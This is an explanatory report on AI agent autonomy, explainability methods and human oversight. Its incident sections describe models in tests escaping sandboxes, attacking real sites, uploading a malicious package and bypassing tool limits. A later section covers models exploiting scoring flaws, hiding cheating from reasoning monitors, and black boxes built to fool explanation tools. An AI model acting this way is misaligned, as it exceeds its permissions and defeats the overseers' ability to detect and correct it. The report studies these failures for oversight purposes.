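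Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt more often. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, so a user who checks every step rarely needs to interrupt. A user who turns approvals off has to step in when something goes wrong, and so moves from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Anthropic interprets the pattern as active monitoring, which is plausible, but these users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the data can't show how many of those turns they watched.

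Part of the trend may also come from differences between the users who reach high session counts and those who don't. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

An agent's pauses to consult the user are another check on its actions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the stops, it asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. People interrupted mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions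 and may not stop at the right moments.

### What agents do outside Claude Code

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its developer interface. About half were for software engineering. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

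The 73% figure probably overstates human involvement. A call counted if a person appeared to be involved in some way, even if they didn't have to approve the action. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, it was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Even if 73% is correct, about 270,000 calls in the sample had no apparent human involvement. Humans were also involved less often in harder work, at 67% of calls for highly complex goals compared with 87% for goals of minimal complexity.

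The 0.8% figure is partly reassuring, since it means most of what agents do can be undone. But it counts every call equally, whether the agent reads a file or emails a customer, so the share of tasks with an irreversible step could be much larger. At that rate, an agent that made 50 calls per task would take, on average, two irreversible actions in every five tasks, which at the bank might include sending a refusal letter.

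Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". The study cites METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 can complete tasks of nearly five hours about half the time. It compares this with real turns, which last about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. Whether the estimate supports the conclusion also depends on how reliable an agent needs to be, and one that fails half of its five-hour tasks is not obviously ready to do them unsupervised. Anthropic's internal figures support the conclusion better, because Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell, though Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

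The study covers one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. The labels are Claude's judgements of its own behaviour. The researchers could not always tell real actions from tests, and some of the actions that looked riskiest were probably security exercises. They also could not see customers' later checks, so a person may review the work of an agent that seems to act alone.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about eight when the user kept control of execution,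 and about 16 when Claude also did most of the planning.

In the June study, a typical prompt led to about 12 actions when the user knew the subject well and five when the user was a novice. This fits the February finding that experienced users give the agent more freedom, although the June study measured knowledge of the task rather than time spent with the tool. It also relies on labels assigned by a model and leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity, and one would expect it to be the least supervised.

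### Incidents in testing

The most serious incidents made public in 2026 happened in tests of hacking ability. The technology news site CTech reported that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic disclosed similar cases at the end of that month. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. They also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of released products, as is normal in such tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software,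 and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. It adds that all four known cases came from tests built by the same partner. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

Human error can't fully explain what the models did, although people had given them false information about where they were. Anthropic tested that explanation in a September follow-up by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

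Anthropic still thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. It notes that the models kept to the exercise, never hid what they had done and in some cases tried to stop. Its argument about instructions is a good one, but it applies only to this type of failure.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's response. A new automated check looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the transcripts of recent internal tests and found that models had used some faulty settings, but it found no further compromise of outside systems.

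### Incidents in everyday work

Milder failures have appeared in work unrelated to hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers tests and the company's own use of Claude. In some cases the model used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In others it reached data that required a fee or an access token, or got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

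Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than those in the hacking tests. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That removes the risk in tests, but an agent in ordinary use often needs the web to do its job.

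OpenAI had a comparable problem when a model built for long tasks worked around its restrictions during internal use. The company paused internal deployment and built new safeguards. The newsletter thezvi praised the pause and the detailed disclosure, but objected that better monitoring doesn't fix the model's underlying tendency to break rules to finish a task. That is a fair description of the model, but a company that has to use imperfect models still needs the monitoring.

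Nobody knows how common such incidents are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them occurred in real use. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect which companies publish incidents more than whose agents misbehave, and other developers may have had just as many without reporting them.

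### How the incidents came to light

The Next Web reported that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find the four cases in its hacking tests. Such a search can only find what an agent has already done, so the company's new check is important because it can block an action before it runs.

A company may also know of an incident and not consider it worth reporting. OpenAI discussed an incident involving a wiki only after Reuters had reported it, and CTech noted that the company did not immediately explain the delay. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed. It added that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting failures that don't look like ordinary security breaches, and promised a framework. The company was also still notifying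 parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

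## What the explainable-AI literature says about transparency and responsibility

Searching an agent's transcripts can show what it did, but people in charge of an AI system often also need to know why. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to tell them, and their usual reference is the 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which covers about 400 works. Later researchers have reused much of it. For example, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review of other reviews, repeats the survey's conditions for when accuracy and interpretability conflict. The survey is mostly about models that make one prediction at a time, so it applies much better to the loan model than to the coding agent.

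### Explanations depend on the audience

The US defence research agency DARPA defined explainable AI as techniques that help people understand, trust and manage AI systems. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues thought this earlier definition left out other purposes, such as fairness. They defined an explainable AI system as one that produces, for a given audience, "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

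On this definition, the same account can explain a model to one person and not to another. A curve of default risk against debt might satisfy the bank's analyst but mean nothing to the applicant. The wording also matters a lot. In a study the survey cites, people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when they read a simple statistical model's results as probabilities, and 46% of the time when they read them as natural frequencies ("30 people out of 100").

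The survey lists nine goals that researchers have for explanations and the main audiences for each. The last column counts the papers the survey cites under each goal, and a paper can appear under more than one goal.

| Goal | What people want from the explanation | Main audiences | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected | 9 |
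| Causality | Hints about causes, to test by other means | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Transferability | Knowledge of the model's limits, to reuse it elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Informativeness | Help in relating the output to their own decision | Everyone | 111 |
| Confidence | Evidence that the model is stable and reliable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
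| Fairness | A view of whether the model treats people unfairly | People affected, regulators | 14 |
| Accessibility | A way for non-experts to help improve the model | Product owners, managers, people affected | 31 |
| Interactivity | The ability to question and adjust the model | Domain experts, people affected | 8 |
| Privacy awareness | Knowledge of what the model has stored about people | People affected, regulators | 1 |

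Fairness and privacy, the two goals aimed directly at regulators and the people affected, account for only 15 of the 246 entries.

Researchers also use the field's terms inconsistently. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, collected definitions from across the field and found that some researchers treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others distinguish them sharply. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues separate the two, treating transparency as a property of the model itself and a post-hoc explanation as something people add to a model that isn't transparent.

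### Three levels of transparency

Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a short points system. An applicant gets two points for more than three missed payments, one point for debts above half a year's income, and minus one for five years in the same job. The bank refuses anyone with two points or more.

This model is simulatable, meaning a person can work through all of it. An applicant with four missed payments, small debts and a steady job scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and gets the loan. A loan officer could check that score by hand.

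If the bank extended the system to 200 facts, nobody could keep it all in mind, but anyone could still look up how many points each fact was worth. The model would then be decomposable, meaning that people can understand each part separately. The inputs must also make sense, so the model would not be decomposable if it used an input called "spending factor 7" that some other program had calculated from bank statements.

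If the points for each fact also depend on several other facts, in thousands of combinations, the parts no longer mean much by themselves. A mathematician could still analyse the formula and work out how it behaves, so the model is algorithmically transparent, which is the weakest level. A decomposable model also meets this standard, and a simulatable model meets all three.

The bank's neural network reaches none of these levels in the survey's classification. But transparency also depends on a model's size. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a single unit of a neural network as simulatable and a very long list of simple rules as not simulatable. Decision trees can also be transparent, but they lose this transparency when engineers combine the predictions of many trees, as they often do to improve accuracy.

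The survey sets no threshold for how large a simulatable model can be, and there probably isn't one. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work out what various models would predict and how the predictions would change if an input changed. People made more mistakes when a model needed more operations.

### Six kinds of post-hoc explanation

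For a model that isn't transparent, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe six kinds of post-hoc explanation. If the neural network refused a loan, the bank could offer:

- a text explanation, such as a generated sentence saying that high debts were the main reason
- a visual explanation, such as a chart of how the predicted risk rises with debt
- a local explanation, which describes how the model behaves only for applicants similar to this one
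- an explanation by example, which shows past applicants whom the model treats as similar
- an explanation by simplification, such as a small decision tree built to copy the network's decisions
- a feature relevance explanation, which gives each fact about the applicant a score for its influence on the result

These kinds of explanation overlap. A popular method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them all through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula is a simplification, and it is also a local explanation because it holds only for applications similar to the original.

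### A worked example of feature relevance

The best-known feature relevance method borrows Shapley values from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee used them to divide a prediction among the facts behind it, and named the method SHAP. The contribution of a feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

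F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in the prediction when i also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when i becomes known, across every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

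In an invented example, a model predicts an applicant's risk of default from two inputs, income and debt. The predicted risk is 0.30 if neither is known, 0.20 with income alone, 0.50 with debt alone and 0.45 with both.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.45 − 0.20 = +0.25 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 |
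| Average | −0.075 | +0.225 |

Income therefore lowers the predicted risk by 0.075 and debt raises it by 0.225. Together they account for the full increase of 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.45. Contributions always add up to the full change, and a missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature matters more, its contribution never falls. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other method of explaining a prediction as a sum of contributions has all three properties.

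Income alone changes the risk by −0.10 and debt alone by +0.20, which would give a risk of 0.40. The other 0.05 comes from the combination of the two, and the formula splits it equally between them. An applicant who saw only the two final contributions could not tell that income and debt had a combined effect.

Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute. The bank's 20 inputs form 1,048,576 possible groups of features, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in general. Software therefore estimates the values, usually by assuming that the features are independent. In effect, it fills in the unknown facts from other applicants, and may combine a tiny income with an enormous mortgage. The training data may contain no such applicant, so the model's predictions for these combinations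 can be strange, and they still go into the average.

Even exact values describe only the model. They can show that debt raised the applicant's score, but not that paying off some debt would make the applicant more likely to repay. They also don't show how the applicant could get the loan. A bank might use a counterfactual explanation for that, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified".

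### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that banks, courts and hospitals should mostly not use black-box models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that they should instead use interpretable models, whose restricted form lets people follow them directly.

Part of the argument is that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the black box, the bank could use the explanation instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't know whether they are among those it gets wrong. This objection is strongest against explanations by simplification. Shapley values always add up to the actual prediction, so they don't fail in quite this way, although they can still mislead.

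An explanation can also match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that race could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it, because race is correlated with age and criminal history. This doesn't settle whether the scores are fair to Black defendants.

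Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must predict less well, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's income or number of arrests. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that uses more than 130 factors. With that many factors, if clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, about 73% of defendants would have at least one error in their form.

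COMPAS is an awkward example, though, because it is a black box mainly for commercial reasons. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence on the loan model. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well, and one of them won a prize.

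Rudin also suggests why this happens. On many datasets, quite different models predict almost equally well, and if there are many good models, at least one is probably simple. This is plausible, but Rudin presents it as an expectation rather than a general proof, and finding the simple model may take a lot of computing and expert time.

### How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree that complex models are not always more accurate. But they think accuracy does trade off against interpretability when the true relationship is complicated, the data cover a wide range of cases, and there are enough data to train a complex model. They hope better post-hoc methods will reduce this trade-off. Their chart of it is a "tentative representation" inspired by DARPA's work. Rudin had already criticised a similar DARPA chart for not being based on data.

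In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. The survey endorses a four-step guideline from an earlier study:

1. Consider the context, including the purpose of the model, the possible harm and the explanations that the audience needs.
2. Prefer interpretable models where possible, and use a black box only when its extra power suits the problem best.
3. If a black box is the choice, weigh its effects on ethics, fairness and safety, check whether explanation tools can provide what is needed, and write a plan that says who will deliver the explanations and when.
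4. Take into account how much the people receiving the explanations can understand.

The disagreement is mainly about the burden of proof. Under the guideline, a bank can choose a black box if it judges that to be the best fit for the problem. Rudin suggests a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since a bank following the guideline would already have most of the figures.

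Later evidence mostly supports Rudin on data that fit in a table. Much of it concerns generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each fact and sometimes for a pair of facts. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives the general form, which for the loan model might be:

risk score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments, years in job) + …

A bank that uses an additive model can plot the curve for each input and see, for example, whether the score jumps after the third missed payment. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compares additive models with black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) calls the result strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability, but notes that the comparison left out other interpretable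 methods.

Additive models do lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many facts at once, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains. The paper also reports that models built from many decision trees generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data, so a bank that wanted the most accurate black box probably wouldn't choose a neural network.

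Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Some methods were reliably better than others at predicting a number. But the ranking was not stable for sorting cases into two groups, such as people who default and people who don't, and nothing they measured about a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best. Methods that searched for the simplest possible model took much longer to train. The study did not compare any of the methods with black boxes, so it provides little evidence about the trade-off. The results suggest that a bank should try several interpretable models before deciding that none is good enough.

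The bank should start with an interpretable loan model and ask anyone who prefers a black box to show what it adds. Developers of a coding agent don't have this choice, because no interpretable model writes software nearly as well as a large language model. Language also meets all of the survey's conditions for a real trade-off between interpretability and performance.

### Responsible AI

An interpretable model can still be unfair, and a refused applicant who fully understands the decision may have no way to challenge it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that XAI "does not suffice on its own" and make it one part of what they call Responsible AI, together with principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability. They cite a review of 32 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other bodies, of which 28 include explainability. This count does not measure how many of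 those organisations provide it.

Fairness has several definitions that can conflict. Suppose that 10% of one group of loan applicants and 20% of another would default, and that a bank has a perfect model, which approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. Its error rates are the same for both groups, as is the share of approved applicants who repay, so it meets two of the three criteria in the survey. It fails the third, equal approval rates, because it approves 90% of one group and 80% of the other. Explanations can't settle which criterion to use, but they can help show that a model relies on something like a postcode, which may stand in for ethnicity.

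The more a bank reveals about its credit model, the easier it may be for outsiders to copy or trick the model, or to learn private information about the people in its training data. Companies also argue that applicants would game a published model. Rudin replies that applicants should find it hard to raise a well-designed credit score without becoming better borrowers, so gaming is usually a sign of bad design.

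Barredo Arrieta and colleagues base their discussion of accountability on European Commission ethics guidelines, which divide it into four parts. Auditability means that internal and external auditors can examine the data, algorithm and design process, and external auditors should always do so if a system affects fundamental rights. Reporting harm includes assessing the system's effects before and during use, and protecting staff who raise concerns. Organisations must also document trade-offs, name a decision maker who answers for them, and not go ahead if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The last part is redress for people whom the system has harmed.

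Explanations help most with audits, somewhat with finding harm, and little with redress. An applicant at the bank who has received a list of Shapley values still needs someone with the authority to reopen the case.

The survey's advice on enforcement is less demanding. It describes two ways for a company to govern its AI, either through committees that approve each project or by making individual employees responsible. It favors the second, with committees only for important special cases, because companies need to move quickly. Two of its authors worked at the telecoms company Telefónica, whose AI principles serve as a main example. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but employees are a weak safeguard when they are under pressure to launch a product.

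### Explaining chains of actions

The survey opens with a claim about autonomy but does not study the subject. It includes human oversight in a list of European principles, without analyzing how much a system does by itself or when a person should be able to stop it. The methods it covers also explain one output at a time. Suppose the coding agent fixing the bank's postcode form abandons a good plan at step 12 and breaks something else at step 30. A feature relevance score might show which words led to the command at step 30, but the mistake that mattered was abandoning the plan at step 12.

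*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well older explanation methods carry over to agents. SHAP and LIME worked reasonably well on a model that sorted job adverts into IT and other jobs. For agents, the researchers had a language model check each run in the records of 50 airline customer-service tasks for six types of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of a booking's current state. Losing track was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this problem and 73.5% of the runs without it.

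They then applied SHAP to a simple model that predicted success from the six marks. This gave a sensible ranking of which problems mattered overall, but could not show where a particular run had gone wrong, because the six marks contain no information about individual steps. The sample is also small, and the paper's figures don't quite agree. Its percentages imply 19 failed runs, while its table of results counts 22. The general point is still sound, since an explanation of an agent has to cover the sequence of actions.

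An agent's own written reasoning is one source for such an explanation, but it can differ from what actually drove the agent's behaviour. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the log of the agent's actions and their results. The method splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acts as if a requirement is settled, whether anything the agent wrote supports this, and whether any outside result, such as the output of a test, supports it. These three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations, four of which count as mismatches between behaviour and evidence. Human reviewers rated the resulting explanations as more faithful and complete than those from a language model simply asked to explain the log.

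For the postcode bug, one requirement would be that the form accepts a postcode with a space. If the agent moves on without testing this or writing anything to support it, the system reports a mismatch. But if the agent writes that the form now works without trying it, the system labels the requirement "self grounded" and counts the behaviour as consistent with the evidence. A programmer reading the report would need to look out for that label, because an agent that is wrong about its own work can easily produce it.

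## Whether explanations help people oversee AI systems

The main argument for explaining AI decisions to the people who oversee them is that someone who can see why a system reached an answer will catch more of its mistakes. For example, a loan officer who reads that a model refused an applicant because of high debts might notice that the debts belong to somebody else, an error the refusal alone would not reveal.

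For this to work, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning it describes what actually drove the model's output. The officer also has to understand it and use it to stop more wrong answers without overruling more right ones. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) warns that testing whether people can guess a model's output from its explanations can mislead about whether they make better decisions with the model.

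### Explanations that misdescribe the model

Someone can deliberately design a black-box model so that explanations of its decisions are wrong. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running altered copies of the input through the model, and these copies are often unrealistic. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that used only race to decide about real people but switched to a harmless rule when the input looked like an altered copy. LIME's explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless rule. A bank could hide discrimination in the same way, so an auditor should test the model on real cases and not rely on the bank's explanations.

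### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Even a faithful explanation can fail to improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Earlier experiments had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants, who could therefore improve just by agreeing with it more. Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced it.

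On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The other two tasks gave the same result.

The average hides two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

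Better explanations did not solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a person did not help significantly more than those chosen by the software. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. A fluent language model can do roughly the same on request. When people saw the arguments for the two most likely answers, they were less inclined to follow the AI when it was wrong, but they also gained less when it was right.

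*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model made people rely on the AI more but hardly changed their accuracy. Much of the increased reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. This experiment was small, and its test statistics suggest about 27 participants. But if explanations do raise confidence without raising accuracy, they are bad for oversight, because a confident person has less reason to check the answer again.

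### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Put simply, a person will check an answer if:

p × L > c

Checking an AI system's answer is worthwhile for a person only if the effort is less than the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the harm a wrong answer would do them. Suppose a loan officer thinks that 5% of a model's refusals are wrong, and would spend 40 minutes to avoid one wrong refusal. Checking a refusal is then worth two minutes of the officer's time. If going through the application takes 15 minutes, the officer will accept the refusal without checking it, and an explanation that takes just as long to assess won't change that.

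Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Some people also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted on the maze. The route went through a wall whenever the exit was wrong.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, which are slow to solve by eye, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. The same route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because it took so much effort to follow. Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as the formula predicts.

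Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations. Anyone can confirm an answer by following the highlighted route, without trusting the AI, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route. A list of Shapley values cannot be checked this way. If it attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts, the officer still has to judge whether debts of that size justify refusing. "Four missed payments since March" is more useful, since the officer can quickly look them up. That would catch an error in the data, but not a model that gives missed payments too much weight.

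An explanation can also help before any particular decision, by showing people what the AI is good at. In two experiments by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. The benefit came from better delegation, and the experiments don't show that people got better at catching the AI's errors.

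### What the reviews of experiments find

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles. People did much better with explained AI advice than with no help, but only slightly better than with the same kind of advice without explanations, so most of the benefit came from the advice. No type of explanation was reliably better than another.

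*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used a stricter standard, comparing people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Across 106 experiments, it found that explanations made no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiments, separating those in which participants learned the correct answer after each case from those in which they didn't.

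The effect sizes below are differences in average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would mean a gain of 0.9 points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with and without explanations, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | Haag |
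| The same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | Haag |
| The same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | Haag |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| The same, with explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | Berger and colleagues |
| The same, with explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | Berger and colleagues |

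The weakest studies in Haag's review found the largest benefits, which suggests that the true effect is even smaller than 0.09.

Berger and colleagues are more optimistic. They think explanations help when people can learn from feedback how far to trust the AI. This is plausible, but only 24 of the 172 results with explanations involved feedback, and no experiment varied the feedback to test its effect. Their measure also can't show that the explanations themselves helped. Bansal and colleagues gave people feedback after every review, and their participants beat the AI by about as much without explanations as with them.

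If feedback is what matters, loan officers are badly placed to benefit, because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

### When the explanation is an agent's own reasoning

Haag's review covers only choices between fixed options, which is far from supervising a coding agent. An agent also explains itself differently, in text that it writes. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of agents in a biology laboratory, describes this "chain-of-thought" as an account that the model produces afterwards and a poor substitute for proper records. That description fits the summary at the end of a job better than the reasoning a model writes while it works, which it can use to reach its answer.

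Even the reasoning a model writes before answering often leaves out what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so someone reading either model's reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

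The researchers also trained models on tasks where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a high score. The models exploited the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

These models are now old, and current ones may have different rates. The hint test is also hard, since a model can follow a hint without writing out any steps. But on a long job, the model may have to work out intermediate steps in text. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that a second model caught 95% of certain kinds of cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

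Written reasoning can help people notice when an AI agent misbehaves, but an agent whose reasoning looks innocent may still have done something wrong. If an agent writes that it plans to fake a test result, somebody should investigate, whether or not the rest of its reasoning is faithful.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. A simpler technique is to train a detector, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*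 (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that caught 95% to 99% of one model's deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers still considered the method too weak to be a robust defence. An overseer can get a useful warning from a model's internals, and sometimes a partial account of how it reached an answer, but not yet a readable explanation of a whole job.

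### More than anyone can read

Someone would still have to read even a faithful record of everything an agent did. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a team of five agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a person checking their two-word answer would need about half an hour to read the 7,230-word log of their conversation.

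Besides being long, the record of an agent's work is scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory. Even someone who reads it all may not learn why the agent chose one tool over another or dropped a constraint. Anyone watching a live run also has to decide what matters before the agent moves on. Passi and Singh think that developers tend to display whatever is easy for the system to produce, such as a scrolling log. They think developers should instead pick out the signs that let a person recognise a serious problem in time to act, an approach they call "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency".

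Developers seem to have reached a similar conclusion about logs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. These developers rarely followed an agent's actions or reasoning as it worked, and most never sought out the reasoning. This may be partly because they gave agents small tasks and checked the results, with one developer reading and approving every line of code.

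Several developers also treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. The plan is tempting to rely on because it is short and easy to read, but it can't show where the agent departed from it. With the bank's postcode bug, for example, the programmer might read a sensible plan to test the form and never learn that the agent skipped the test.

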